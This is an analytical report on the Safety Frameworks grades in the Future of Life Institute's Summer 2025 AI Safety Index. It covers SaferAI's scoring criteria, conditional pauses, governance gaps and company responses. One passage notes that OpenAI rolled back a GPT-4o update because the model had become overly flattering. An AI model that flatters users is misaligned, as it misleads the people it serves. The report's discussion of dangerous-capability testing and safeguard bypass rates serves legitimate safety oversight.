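# The Safety Frameworks grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Summer 2025

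## What the Index graded, how it graded, and the results

The AI Safety Index is a report card on the safety practices of leading AI companies, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. A panel of outside experts gives the grades. The second edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2025), came out on 17 July 2025 and covered seven companies in six domains. One domain, Safety Frameworks, dealt with the documents in which companies set out how they will keep their most advanced models from causing a catastrophe, and no company got more than a C in it.

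| Company | Grade | Domain score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.0 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | 1.5 |
| xAI | D+ | 1.5 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.5 |
| Zhipu AI | F | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0 |

The domain score is the average of the reviewers' letter grades, converted to numbers on the US grade-point scale (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C, 1.3 for a D+, 0 for an F). FLI seems to round down when it converts a score back into a letter. For instance, Anthropic's overall score of 2.64 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but FLI gave it a C+. In Safety Frameworks, the three companies with a D+ scored exactly halfway between a D+ and a C-, and Anthropic scored halfway between a C and a C+.

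Safety Frameworks counted for one sixth of the overall grade. Anthropic had the highest overall grade (C+, 2.64), followed by OpenAI (C, 2.10), Google DeepMind (C-, 1.76), xAI (D, 1.23), Meta (D, 1.06), Zhipu AI (F, 0.62) and DeepSeek (F, 0.37).

### Safety frameworks and conditional pauses

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. METR, a non-profit that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

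Most frameworks rest on if-then rules. In a typical one, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3 (for "AI Safety Level"), if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-3 guards against misuse of the model and against non-state attackers stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

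To test whether a model has reached that threshold, Anthropic first checks whether it is notably more capable than the last model that was fully tested. New tests are required if "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, has risen fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated. The testers use versions without safety training, because a model that refuses dangerous questions may still be able to answer them. If Anthropic then cannot show that the model is well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

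A conditional pause is a promise to stop developing or deploying a model if stated dangers appear and the required safeguards are not in place. Meta (2025) has a plain version in its Frontier AI Framework, which sorts models into three levels of risk:

- Moderate: the model gives no significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and Meta may release it.
- High: the model gives significant help, though not enough to make such an attack possible, and Meta will not release it unless it can bring the risk down.
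- Critical: the model would uniquely enable a key part of such an attack and Meta cannot reduce the risk, so development stops.

Anthropic would take more steps before pausing. If the ASL-3 protections are not ready, the company may use temporary measures that provide the same assurance. If it cannot, it will withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem is security. It will also pause training any model at least as capable until the stricter security is in place. Anthropic says the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

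Not every framework has a pause. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting development in eight. (For Google DeepMind it read version 3.0, a later text than the one the panel graded.)

### What the companies had promised in Seoul

Most of the companies in the Index had promised to publish a safety framework. On 21 May 2024, the first day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed voluntary commitments. The two governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publish a framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in early 2025.

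The commitments also specify much of what a framework should contain. A company should name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how it chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should say how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. Every signatory had therefore accepted a conditional pause in principle, and its framework was supposed to give the details. The companies also agreed to explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking their work.

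Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI signed. DeepSeek was not among the sixteen signatories. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, had published no framework when the panel graded it, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of frameworks, still lists it among the signatories without one.

The text sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. In the British government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany it. Bengio later sat on the panel for the first edition of the Index.

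### FLI and the panel

FLI dates from 2014 and has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. It argues for binding law on AI, and it used the grades to make that argument on the day they came out. In the press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025), FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, said the findings showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and called for legally binding safety standards like those for medicine, food and aeroplanes. In February 2026 FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

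This gives FLI an interest in the outcome, since low grades for voluntary policies support its case for legislation. FLI collected the evidence, picked the reviewers and supplied the grading scale, but did not give the grades itself.

Six people did that. Four are academics who work on AI:

- Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI
- David Krueger of the University of Montreal
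- Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT
- Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal

The other two work on governance and policy. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation. Hadfield-Menell joined the panel in place of Bengio, who no longer had the time. Another member, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, did not take part in this edition because of a family emergency.

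The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), says the reviewers volunteered. FLI says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Some hold firm views on the subject. Krueger's research aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, and Russell said in the press release that no company was doing enough. A panel of corporate risk managers, for example, might have graded differently, though it is hard to guess whether higher or lower. FLI concedes that reviewers' backgrounds influence their assessments.

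### From documents to grades

FLI collected evidence from 24 March to 24 June 2025. Its staff gathered public material on all six domains. On 28 May they also sent the companies a survey of 34 questions, with answers due by 17 June. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not.

For Safety Frameworks the evidence was narrower than for the other domains. The grading sheet, the dossier that each reviewer received, covered only the framework documents and left out other sources such as model cards, the technical reports that companies publish alongside new models. Five companies had a document to grade:

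- Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2, in force from 14 May 2025
- OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, version 2, dated 15 April 2025
- Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework, version 2.0
- Meta: Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1
- xAI: Risk Management Framework, a draft dated 20 February 2025

Two of these, Anthropic's and OpenAI's, came out while FLI was still collecting evidence. In its draft, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to future models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. Four months later the grading sheet still used the draft, so xAI received its D+ for a document that covered none of the models it had built or was building.

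FLI used an existing analysis of the five frameworks by SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in AI risk management, rather than analysing the texts itself. SaferAI had scored each framework against a long list of weighted criteria under four headings: how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. SaferAI revises its scores continuously, and FLI copied them into the grading sheet as they stood on 24 June. Reviewers could also consult the quotations from the frameworks on which SaferAI had based each score.

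The panel then had until 9 July to submit grades. Each participating reviewer gave every company a single letter for the whole domain, from A+ to F, and could add a short justification. Reviewers could weight the four headings as they saw fit and did not have to follow SaferAI's percentages. FLI acknowledges that this freedom may have introduced inconsistencies. It averaged the letters to get each company's domain score.

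The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades confidential and says on its web page for the edition that it does so to get candid assessments. Readers therefore cannot see how far the reviewers agreed. A score of 1.5 could come from two similar grades, such as a C- and a D+, or from two very different ones, such as a B and an F.

FLI also doesn't say how many people graded this domain. Reviewers graded only the domains that suited their expertise, so the number may be well below six. We can infer from Anthropic's score of 2.15 that there could have been just two graders, since one C+ (2.3) and one C (2.0) average exactly 2.15. Three or five graders do not fit, because no three or five grades on this scale average 2.15, even after rounding to two decimal places. That leaves two, four or six. With two graders, the entire gap between Anthropic and OpenAI could result from one person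 giving Anthropic a C+ instead of a C. Given that possibility, it would be unwise to read much into the order of those two companies.

### What the letters mean

Each domain of the Index has its own grading scale. For Safety Frameworks, the letter expresses how confident the reviewer is that the framework will prevent a catastrophe:

- A: it virtually guarantees prevention
- B: high confidence
- C: moderate confidence
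- D: low confidence
- F: very low confidence, or no framework at all

This is an absolute standard, so all seven companies could have earned an A, or all seven an F. A company could also have the highest score every year without ever reaching a B. Anthropic's C was the highest score, and it means that reviewers, taken together, had moderate confidence that its policy would prevent a catastrophe. That is a poor result for a risk of mass death.

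FLI's grading scale attached no probabilities to "moderate" or "low", so two reviewers with the same estimate of the danger could still choose different letters. The scale also gave the same F to a framework judged to be failing and to the absence of one. Zhipu AI and DeepSeek got their Fs because they had published no comparable framework, so there was no text to judge. FLI calls its own method "rather Western-centric" and points out that China already regulates generative AI, which gives companies there less reason to write their own policies. That is a fair point about DeepSeek, but a weaker one about Zhipu AI, which had made promises in Seoul that DeepSeek had not.

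A good Safety Frameworks grade would also not show that a company follows its framework. FLI could not independently verify companies' claims, and it graded the testing of current models in a separate domain, Risk Assessment. A company's scores in the two domains can differ widely. xAI scored 1.5 for its draft framework but 0 for Risk Assessment, where the panel found that it lacked basic documentation of tests for critical risks.

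## What the scoring of the framework documents found

SaferAI judged the five frameworks against practices that older high-risk industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, already follow. It divided those practices into 66 criteria and gave each framework a percentage on every one. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% means that a framework does not mention the practice, and 100% means that the company handles it in an exemplary way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a later SaferAI study, defines the steps in between. A bare mention gets 10%, a partial treatment 25%, a decent one with important gaps 50%, and thorough ones 75% or 90%. Non-committal wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" gets less than "we will".

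The four parts of the assessment each count for a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for, and how it thinks they could come about
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurements tell it that a model is getting too dangerous
- Risk treatment: its safeguards, and how it checks that they work
- Risk governance: who makes the decisions, who can object and who checks up on them

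Within each part, SaferAI gave more weight to the criteria it considered more important. Because the weights are nested, some criteria count for only a small share of the total score. A policy to halt development, for example, counts for 20% of a subsection that makes up 65% of the second part, which is a quarter of the total. The policy therefore makes up 3.25% of the total (0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25), and a company without one could in theory still score almost 97%.

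### Risk tolerance and the two indicators

A company's risk tolerance is the highest level of risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a less than 1% chance per year of economic damage above $500 million. A company can't measure such a probability directly, so it needs substitutes that it can measure. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is becoming, usually a result from a test of its abilities. A key control indicator is a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as how often people trick the model into giving forbidden help.

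Suppose a company adopts the $500 million tolerance for cyberattacks. It works out what an attacker would need from a model and concludes that the danger begins once the model can solve half of a set of professional-level hacking problems. It also concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable if fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed. The two indicators form an if-then rule. If the model solves half the problems, fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass the safeguards may succeed, and if the company cannot meet that limit, it stops until it can.

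Without a stated risk tolerance, outsiders cannot tell whether "half" and "1%" are sensible numbers. There is no standard figure to use instead because, as METR notes, there is no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable.

None of the five frameworks contained a complete if-then rule of this kind. The companies did better on the "if" than on the "then". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 90% for describing in words the abilities that would trigger action. OpenAI scored 90% and Anthropic 75% for describing in words the safeguards required against misuse, but all five companies scored 0% for putting a number on those safeguards. Outsiders therefore have no figure against which to check a company's claim that its safeguards are good enough.

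### The totals

The Future of Life Institute gave the panel these scores:

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28% | 26% | 40% | 48% | 36% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 34% | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Meta | 33% | 36% | 19% | 15% | 26% |
| Google DeepMind | 17% | 31% | 23% | 16% | 22% |
| xAI | 5% | 31% | 18% | 23% | 19% |

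The total is the plain average of the four parts. For Anthropic that is (28 + 26 + 40 + 48) / 4 = 35.5, which SaferAI rounded up to 36. (Anyone checking the figures against the Index should watch the columns, because SaferAI's tables put Meta before xAI and the Index's scorecard does the reverse.)

Anthropic owes its first place to governance. Without that part, OpenAI would lead with an average of 32%, followed by Anthropic at 31% and Meta at 29%. Anthropic had the lowest score of the five for analysis and evaluation. Meta had the highest score in both of the first two parts and the lowest in governance, so its document was comparatively thorough about what might go wrong but contained little about who would deal with it.

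### How well the companies analyse risk

SaferAI gave its lowest scores for the search for unknown risks. One way to look for them is open-ended red teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI scored 3% for this and the other four companies scored 0%. No company scored above 10% for explaining why it had left out certain known risks.

This is a serious gap, because a framework's rules apply only to the dangers on its list, and a model that turned out to be dangerous in some other way would not cross any threshold. OpenAI had done better in an earlier version of its framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that the company had set up a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk and admitted that the existing list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

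xAI scored highest for stating a risk tolerance, with 57%, followed by Meta (24%), OpenAI (16%), Anthropic (7%) and Google DeepMind (3%). It was the only company to get any credit for expressing its tolerance fully in numbers, as a severity multiplied by a probability. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or badly injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. All five companies scored 0% for asking the public or regulators how much risk would be acceptable, although the public would bear most of that risk.

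xAI's lead is less impressive next to its score for risk modelling, which was 1%. Risk modelling means working out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to a disaster. A company that sets a limit without doing this has no way of knowing when it is about to exceed the limit.

Meta scored highest for risk modelling, with 69%, ahead of Anthropic (41%), OpenAI (36%) and Google DeepMind (25%). Its framework starts from a catastrophic outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, and works backwards. It describes how an attack might run, from breaking in to finding and stealing sensitive data, at far less than the black-market price. It then names an ability that would make the attack possible, which is solving complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Testers can check for that ability, but Meta scored 0% for numerical risk thresholds,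 so they would still have to decide for themselves how many challenges a model can solve before the risk is too high.

Anthropic received the only 100% scores on the grading sheet, on two criteria covering a company's rules for when to repeat its tests. OpenAI scored 0% on both. These rules matter because even a good threshold is of limited use if a company can go a long time without checking whether its models have reached it.

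### Whether the promises would hold

A careful analysis of risk will not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model if nobody has the duty to act on it. Six of SaferAI's criteria bear on this directly:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to halt development | 50% | 25% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
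| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Central risk function | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Together the six make up only about an eighth of the total, so a company's total is a poor guide to whether the company would keep its promises under commercial pressure.

Meta's 90% for halting development rests on unusually firm wording. Meta writes that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical level. But a model counts as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, which depends on what people can already do without it. If a rival's model already offered attackers the same help, Meta could argue that its own model was not critical. Meta also scored 0% for a board committee, a risk officer and internal audit, so the people who want to release a model could also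 decide whether it is critical.

Anthropic's safeguards also depend partly on what its competitors do. If another developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause has some justification, since a careful company that stops alone may lose the market to a careless one. But if every company sets its safeguards according to what the others do, standards can fall across the industry without any company formally breaking a promise.

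SaferAI scored OpenAI at 90% for its board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, because the company's framework gives the committee the right to demand reports and review decisions. If necessary, the board can overturn a decision or order a different course. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but its framework does not give a board committee similar powers, and it got 25%. SaferAI separately scored Anthropic at 75% for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that the company consults on changes to the policy.

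Some of the higher marks look weaker on a close reading of the frameworks. Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed every step without judging whether the safeguards worked. OpenAI provides for outside checks on its security and for stress tests of its safeguards, but not for an audit of whether it is following the framework as a whole.

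Anthropic was also the only company with anything like an executive risk officer. SaferAI's ideal officer oversees the process and can challenge decisions but is not responsible for the risk. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fits that description. It seems doubtful, because the officer makes the final decision together with the chief executive and so would have to challenge their own decisions.

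### What the score of a text can show

SaferAI's percentages measure what a company has committed to in writing. That is worth measuring, because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment if the commitment is too vague. But a high score is not evidence that the company does what it committed to.

xAI is the clearest case. For sharing the results of its tests it scored 90%, level with Anthropic and ahead of the other three. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, which Stelling and colleagues cite as a failure to follow through on a stated commitment. xAI might reply that its draft covered only future models, but then the 90% was for a promise that did not apply to the model people were about to use.

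Scoring framework documents can also understate what a company does. Anthropic scored 0% on open-ended red teaming, although it had published research on the practice in 2022. It got no credit because its framework did not mention the practice and SaferAI could not tell whether the company still did it. Google DeepMind similarly objected in July 2025 that SaferAI's own ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account, Semafor reported.

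DeepMind had a point, but SaferAI had reasons for scoring only the frameworks. Its first ratings, in October 2024, covered all public documents, including model cards and research papers. It narrowed the scope because a paper may describe something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a standing commitment, and because large companies would gain an advantage just by publishing more. The choice affects the ranking. SaferAI put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and other safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The change in scope also accounts for part of Meta's rise from 14% in 2024 to 22% in July 2025, which MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) presented as an improvement.

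Another limitation is that SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could set a threshold that is precise but far too high to catch a dangerous model, and still score well for precision. It could also hire auditors with too little expertise or independence and still get credit for having them.

### The study of twelve frameworks

In December 2025 SaferAI published its wider study, which it revised in March 2026. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks, using 65 criteria in the same four equally weighted parts. The totals ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, with a median of 18%. OpenAI had 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. These five companies therefore finished in the same order as in June, each between one and five points lower. (Third place went to G42, an AI company from the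 United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework.)

SaferAI changed its list of criteria only slightly, condensing those on unknown risks and testing frequency and adding two on spotting new risks after a model's release. The scores for individual criteria changed much more. On the policy for halting development, Meta's score fell from 90% to 50% and OpenAI's rose from 25% to 50%, while Anthropic's stayed at 50%. Meta's score for risk modelling fell from 69% to 41%. Only xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so revisions cannot explain the changes in Meta's and OpenAI's scores.

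The researchers say they keep their method fixed so readers can follow a company's progress. The scores for halting suggest that this works better for totals than for single criteria. In June, Meta seemed to have by far the strongest promise to stop, but in the later study it tied for first with three other companies, including xAI. Stelling and colleagues concede that scoring involves judgement and that reasonable people might disagree, particularly over ambiguous language. They publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score so readers can check them. But a gap of 20 or 30 points between two companies on one criterion should be given little weight. The zeros are more reliable, because people can more easily agree that something is missing than on how good it is.

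Stelling and colleagues call their criteria "an aspirational benchmark" and suggest that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic's 34% is therefore a score against that benchmark, not a measure of how much it had done of what was feasible in 2025. To estimate what was feasible, the researchers combined the best scores that any company had achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all of these practices would have scored 51%, nearly three times the median.

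The room for improvement varied widely by area. In risk analysis and evaluation, even the combined best practices reached only 28%, against a median of 17%. The youth of the field is a good explanation for these low scores, as nobody yet knows how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence. In governance, the best practices reached 75%, against a median of 20%, and the median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%. The field's youth is a much weaker explanation for the low medians in governance, because banks have long had risk officers and internal auditors, and a company doesn't need a new science of AI to appoint them.

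Copying the highest-scoring text would not necessarily make a company safer. On 24 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five had the highest score. Those companies may have better practices, or they may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them.

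## What the reviewers criticised and how companies replied

SaferAI had checked each framework against a list of practices, and the reviewers then had to decide how far they trusted the frameworks to prevent a catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published only a summary of their reasons for this domain, which takes up less than a page of the full report and includes one short quotation from a reviewer. FLI does not say how many reviewers made each point, so a view attributed to "the panel" may come from only one or two people.

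### What the reviewers praised

The reviewers credited four of the five companies with a particular strength:

- Anthropic: its approach to identifying and reducing risks
- OpenAI: its commitment to publish the results of its tests
- Google DeepMind: its alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model becomes dangerous
- Meta: its provisions for ongoing monitoring, and its threat modelling (risk modelling, in SaferAI's terms)

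FLI lists no strengths for xAI, although the company got the same score as Google DeepMind and Meta. It advises xAI to bring its draft framework up to the level of Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

Some of this praise fits SaferAI's scores. Anthropic scored highest for risk treatment, and Meta scored highest for risk modelling. The praise for Meta's monitoring is harder to explain, because SaferAI gave Meta only 26% for continuous monitoring, compared with 56% for Anthropic and 40% for OpenAI. SaferAI also rated OpenAI below Anthropic and xAI for sharing test results. The reviewers may have cared more about publication, whereas SaferAI's criterion covers sharing with any relevant party, or they may have read the same passages more generously.

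### What they criticised

The reviewers' main criticism was that the frameworks cover too few risks, which FLI calls "overarching". FLI does not list the missing risks. SaferAI scored the frameworks on how well they cover the risks known from research, giving Anthropic and OpenAI 50% each and the other three companies 25% each.

For example, other evidence that FLI gave the panel shows that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 97 hacking challenges and three simulated networks, and published detailed results. Anthropic's framework tracked hacking as a danger but set no formal threshold for it, so even a finding that the model was an excellent hacker would not have automatically required stricter safeguards.

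The Seoul commitments asked only for frameworks on severe risks, so a framework should not lose marks for leaving out copyright or biased hiring tools. That does not excuse the gap on hacking, because OpenAI and Meta both treat hacking as a possible source of catastrophe. In FLI's press release, Hardin reported the panel's concern that competition was pushing companies to neglect safety or "define it too narrowly".

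The reviewers also objected to the lack of outside oversight, which FLI describes as a fundamental weakness of the frameworks. If a company designs a test, runs it and interprets the result, outsiders can do little except trust the company. The reviewers gave OpenAI and Anthropic some credit for early efforts to involve outsiders, though SaferAI's scores suggest those efforts had not gone far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 10% for having third parties vet how they test their models for dangerous abilities, and Meta and xAI scored 0%.

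The panel also found that no company had set out a concrete, externally verifiable trigger for a conditional pause. SaferAI had scored Meta at 90% for its policy on halting development, but that score measured whether Meta promised to stop, while the reviewers wanted to know whether outsiders could tell when it should.

Meta made a firm promise to stop but set no numerical thresholds. xAI scored highest for such thresholds, at 75%, but had very little policy for halting development. A trigger that combined Meta's promise with xAI's thresholds would have been close to what the panel was asking for, though someone outside the company would still have had to run the test or check the result.

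A company could reply that nobody yet knows where to set numerical thresholds. That is a reasonable defence of imprecise thresholds but a poor reason to refuse verification, because a company could still let outsiders, such as a named independent group, decide whether a model has crossed a vague threshold.

The reviewers' last specific complaint was that the companies had no reliable way of enforcing their promises. A company writes its own framework and can change it, and no one outside can make it pause. In its summary of the Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that companies had already abandoned earlier voluntary commitments, and it called for independent checks of their risk assessments and legally binding oversight. The legal remedy is FLI's own conclusion, and a reader could accept the panel's finding about enforcement but prefer another remedy, such as contracts with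 insurers or a stronger board.

The panel concluded that no company could be trusted with high confidence to prevent catastrophic risks. This adds little to the grades, since "high confidence" is the definition of a B and no company received a B. The reviewers did think the frameworks were slowly improving.

### How judgement changed the order

Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind and xAI in SaferAI's totals, but the panel gave all three the same score. FLI attributes such differences to the weights that reviewers chose. In the one example it describes, a reviewer gave most weight to risk treatment and risk governance, reasoning that the quality of a company's understanding of risk "is kind of moot" if nobody has both the job of acting on it and the authority to do so.

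The effect is easy to see by averaging only two of SaferAI's four parts at a time:

| Company | All four parts | Identification and analysis only | Treatment and governance only | Panel's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 36% | 27% | 44% | 2.15 |
| OpenAI | 34% | 30.5% | 37% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 26% | 34.5% | 17% | 1.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 24% | 19.5% | 1.5 |
| xAI | 19% | 18% | 20.5% | 1.5 |

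Meta's lead over Google DeepMind and xAI disappears when only treatment and governance are counted. The three companies are then within four points of each other, which fits their equal D+ grades. Meta would have come first of all five companies on identification and analysis alone, so its rank depends almost entirely on what a reviewer thinks a framework is for.

This is an illustration. The panel had no formula, and FLI does not give the weights this reviewer used or describe anyone else's. The three scores could also be equal because letter grades are coarse, or because reviewers' differing grades happened to average out.

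The weights cannot fully explain the grades either. Anthropic's highest score on the four parts was 48%, for governance, so no weighting could lift its total above 48%. To turn that into a C, a reviewer had to judge separately how much confidence such a document deserves.

The reviewer's argument has a weakness, because people with plenty of authority can still guard against the wrong danger if they have misunderstood the risk. It still seems reasonable to give governance more weight, without ignoring the rest, because a capable risk officer can commission a better analysis, while a company that had only the analysis would still have to appoint the officer.

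### What three companies told FLI

The survey answers from OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI probably had little effect on the Safety Frameworks grades. The Future of Life Institute gave the reviewers all the responses but included none in the grading sheet for this domain. Taking part in the survey earned credit under a different domain, Information Sharing. Several of the answers are still directly relevant to the panel's criticisms.

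All three companies described their framework as published, with implementation in progress. Zhipu AI's answer contradicts FLI, which found no published framework and advised the company to publish one. FLI does not explain the discrepancy. The survey had no option for a company implementing an unpublished framework, so Zhipu AI may have picked the nearest one. xAI also described its progress generously, since its published document was a draft for future models.

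xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing Grok 3, its leading model at the time. SaferAI had scored xAI's draft safety framework at 50% for involving external auditors. Zhipu AI said it had commissioned such tests, but explained only that it intended to share its model with certain organisations, which it would not name.

OpenAI gave by far the fullest answer. Before releasing its o3 model, it gave access to government institutes in the United States and Britain and to three independent groups: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI said that it paid some testers but that payment did not depend on what they found. However, the testers' findings from before the release were covered by non-disclosure agreements or needed OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its own report on the model. The public would therefore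 have depended on OpenAI to hear about anything alarming the testers found in that period.

FLI also asked whether each company had a written policy of telling the authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the risk level at which its own framework forbids deployment. OpenAI and xAI said they had no such policy. Zhipu AI, the only respondent with an F, was also the only one to report having a policy, which it said required it to notify a regulator.

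Staff could also help enforce the frameworks, since they are the most likely to notice when a company breaks its own rules. OpenAI said that its whistleblowing policy explicitly covers violations of its safety framework. xAI ticked several other kinds of safety concern but not that one. It also reported four full-time technical staff on its safety teams, three working on research and model improvements and one on product safety. That is a small group to carry out a leading AI developer's framework.

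OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that has reached the "Critical" level of capability, or that the company expects will reach it, whether or not it plans to release the model. In its answer about models used only inside the company, OpenAI said that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. Waiting is sensible in one way, because the company will know more by then. But it also makes the rules for the most dangerous models provisional, which matters for pauses because OpenAI may rewrite those rules just when they are about to constrain it.

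Three companies gave some evidence that they can reverse a release. xAI and Zhipu AI said they had successfully tested a full rollback in the past twelve months. OpenAI told FLI that within the past year it had rolled back an update to GPT-4o because the model had become overly flattering. But OpenAI lost little by withdrawing an update that was annoying its customers. Withdrawing a popular and profitable model because of a danger that customers could not see would be much harder.

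FLI could not check any of these answers. Zhipu AI, for example, said it had fine-tuned its model on dangerous tasks in at least three areas to see how harmful it could become, and listed biology, chemistry, hacking, persuasion and politics. FLI found no published tests of that model's dangerous capabilities. Zhipu AI may have done the work without publishing it, but reviewers have little evidence to judge by.

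More companies answered the survey in later editions. *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered for the Winter 2025 edition. Five of nine answered for the Summer 2026 edition, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, which named Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the ones that did not. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had therefore started to answer, and xAI had stopped. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies and that the higher participation "shows that they care". But he runs the organisation behind the survey, and a company may also answer simply because its rivals do.

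### What companies told the press

In July 2025 Google DeepMind was the only company to respond in the main press reports. The Guardian's *AI firms ‘unprepared’ for dangers of building human-level systems, report warns* (2025) quoted a DeepMind spokesperson on publication day, and the newspaper had also asked the other six companies for comment. TIME carried a longer version of the statement. DeepMind said that both FLI's and SaferAI's reports overlooked some of its safety efforts and did not take account of "all of the industry benchmarks". It said its approach "extends well beyond what's captured". Anthropic did not immediately respond to TIME.

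One company's reply covered two whole reports together. None of the company statements in The Guardian, TIME or Semafor specifically addressed the Safety Frameworks grades or answered the panel's points about pauses or outside oversight.

The companies came closest to replying in December 2025, after the next edition. An OpenAI spokesperson told Euronews (2025), "We share our safety frameworks, evaluations, and research to help advance industry standards". Reviewers had criticised OpenAI for ambiguous safety thresholds, and publishing a framework does not make its thresholds clearer. In The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025), Google DeepMind promised to keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities". xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what appeared to be an automated response.

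### Objections to the grades

DeepMind's complaint raises the general problem that public documents miss much of what a company does. FLI largely concedes this, admitting that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little, and that focusing on documents may undervalue things like safety culture. For instance, it could not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. FLI tried to fill such gaps with its survey, which DeepMind had not answered.

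SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contained few solid commitments. In Safety Frameworks, DeepMind could address this itself by promising to continue what it already does.

The complaint does point to a mismatch in the grading, though. Confidence that a framework will prevent a catastrophe depends partly on whether the company follows it, and reviewers who had only the text had to guess whether it would. They may have graded careful companies with vague documents too harshly and careless companies with good documents too generously.

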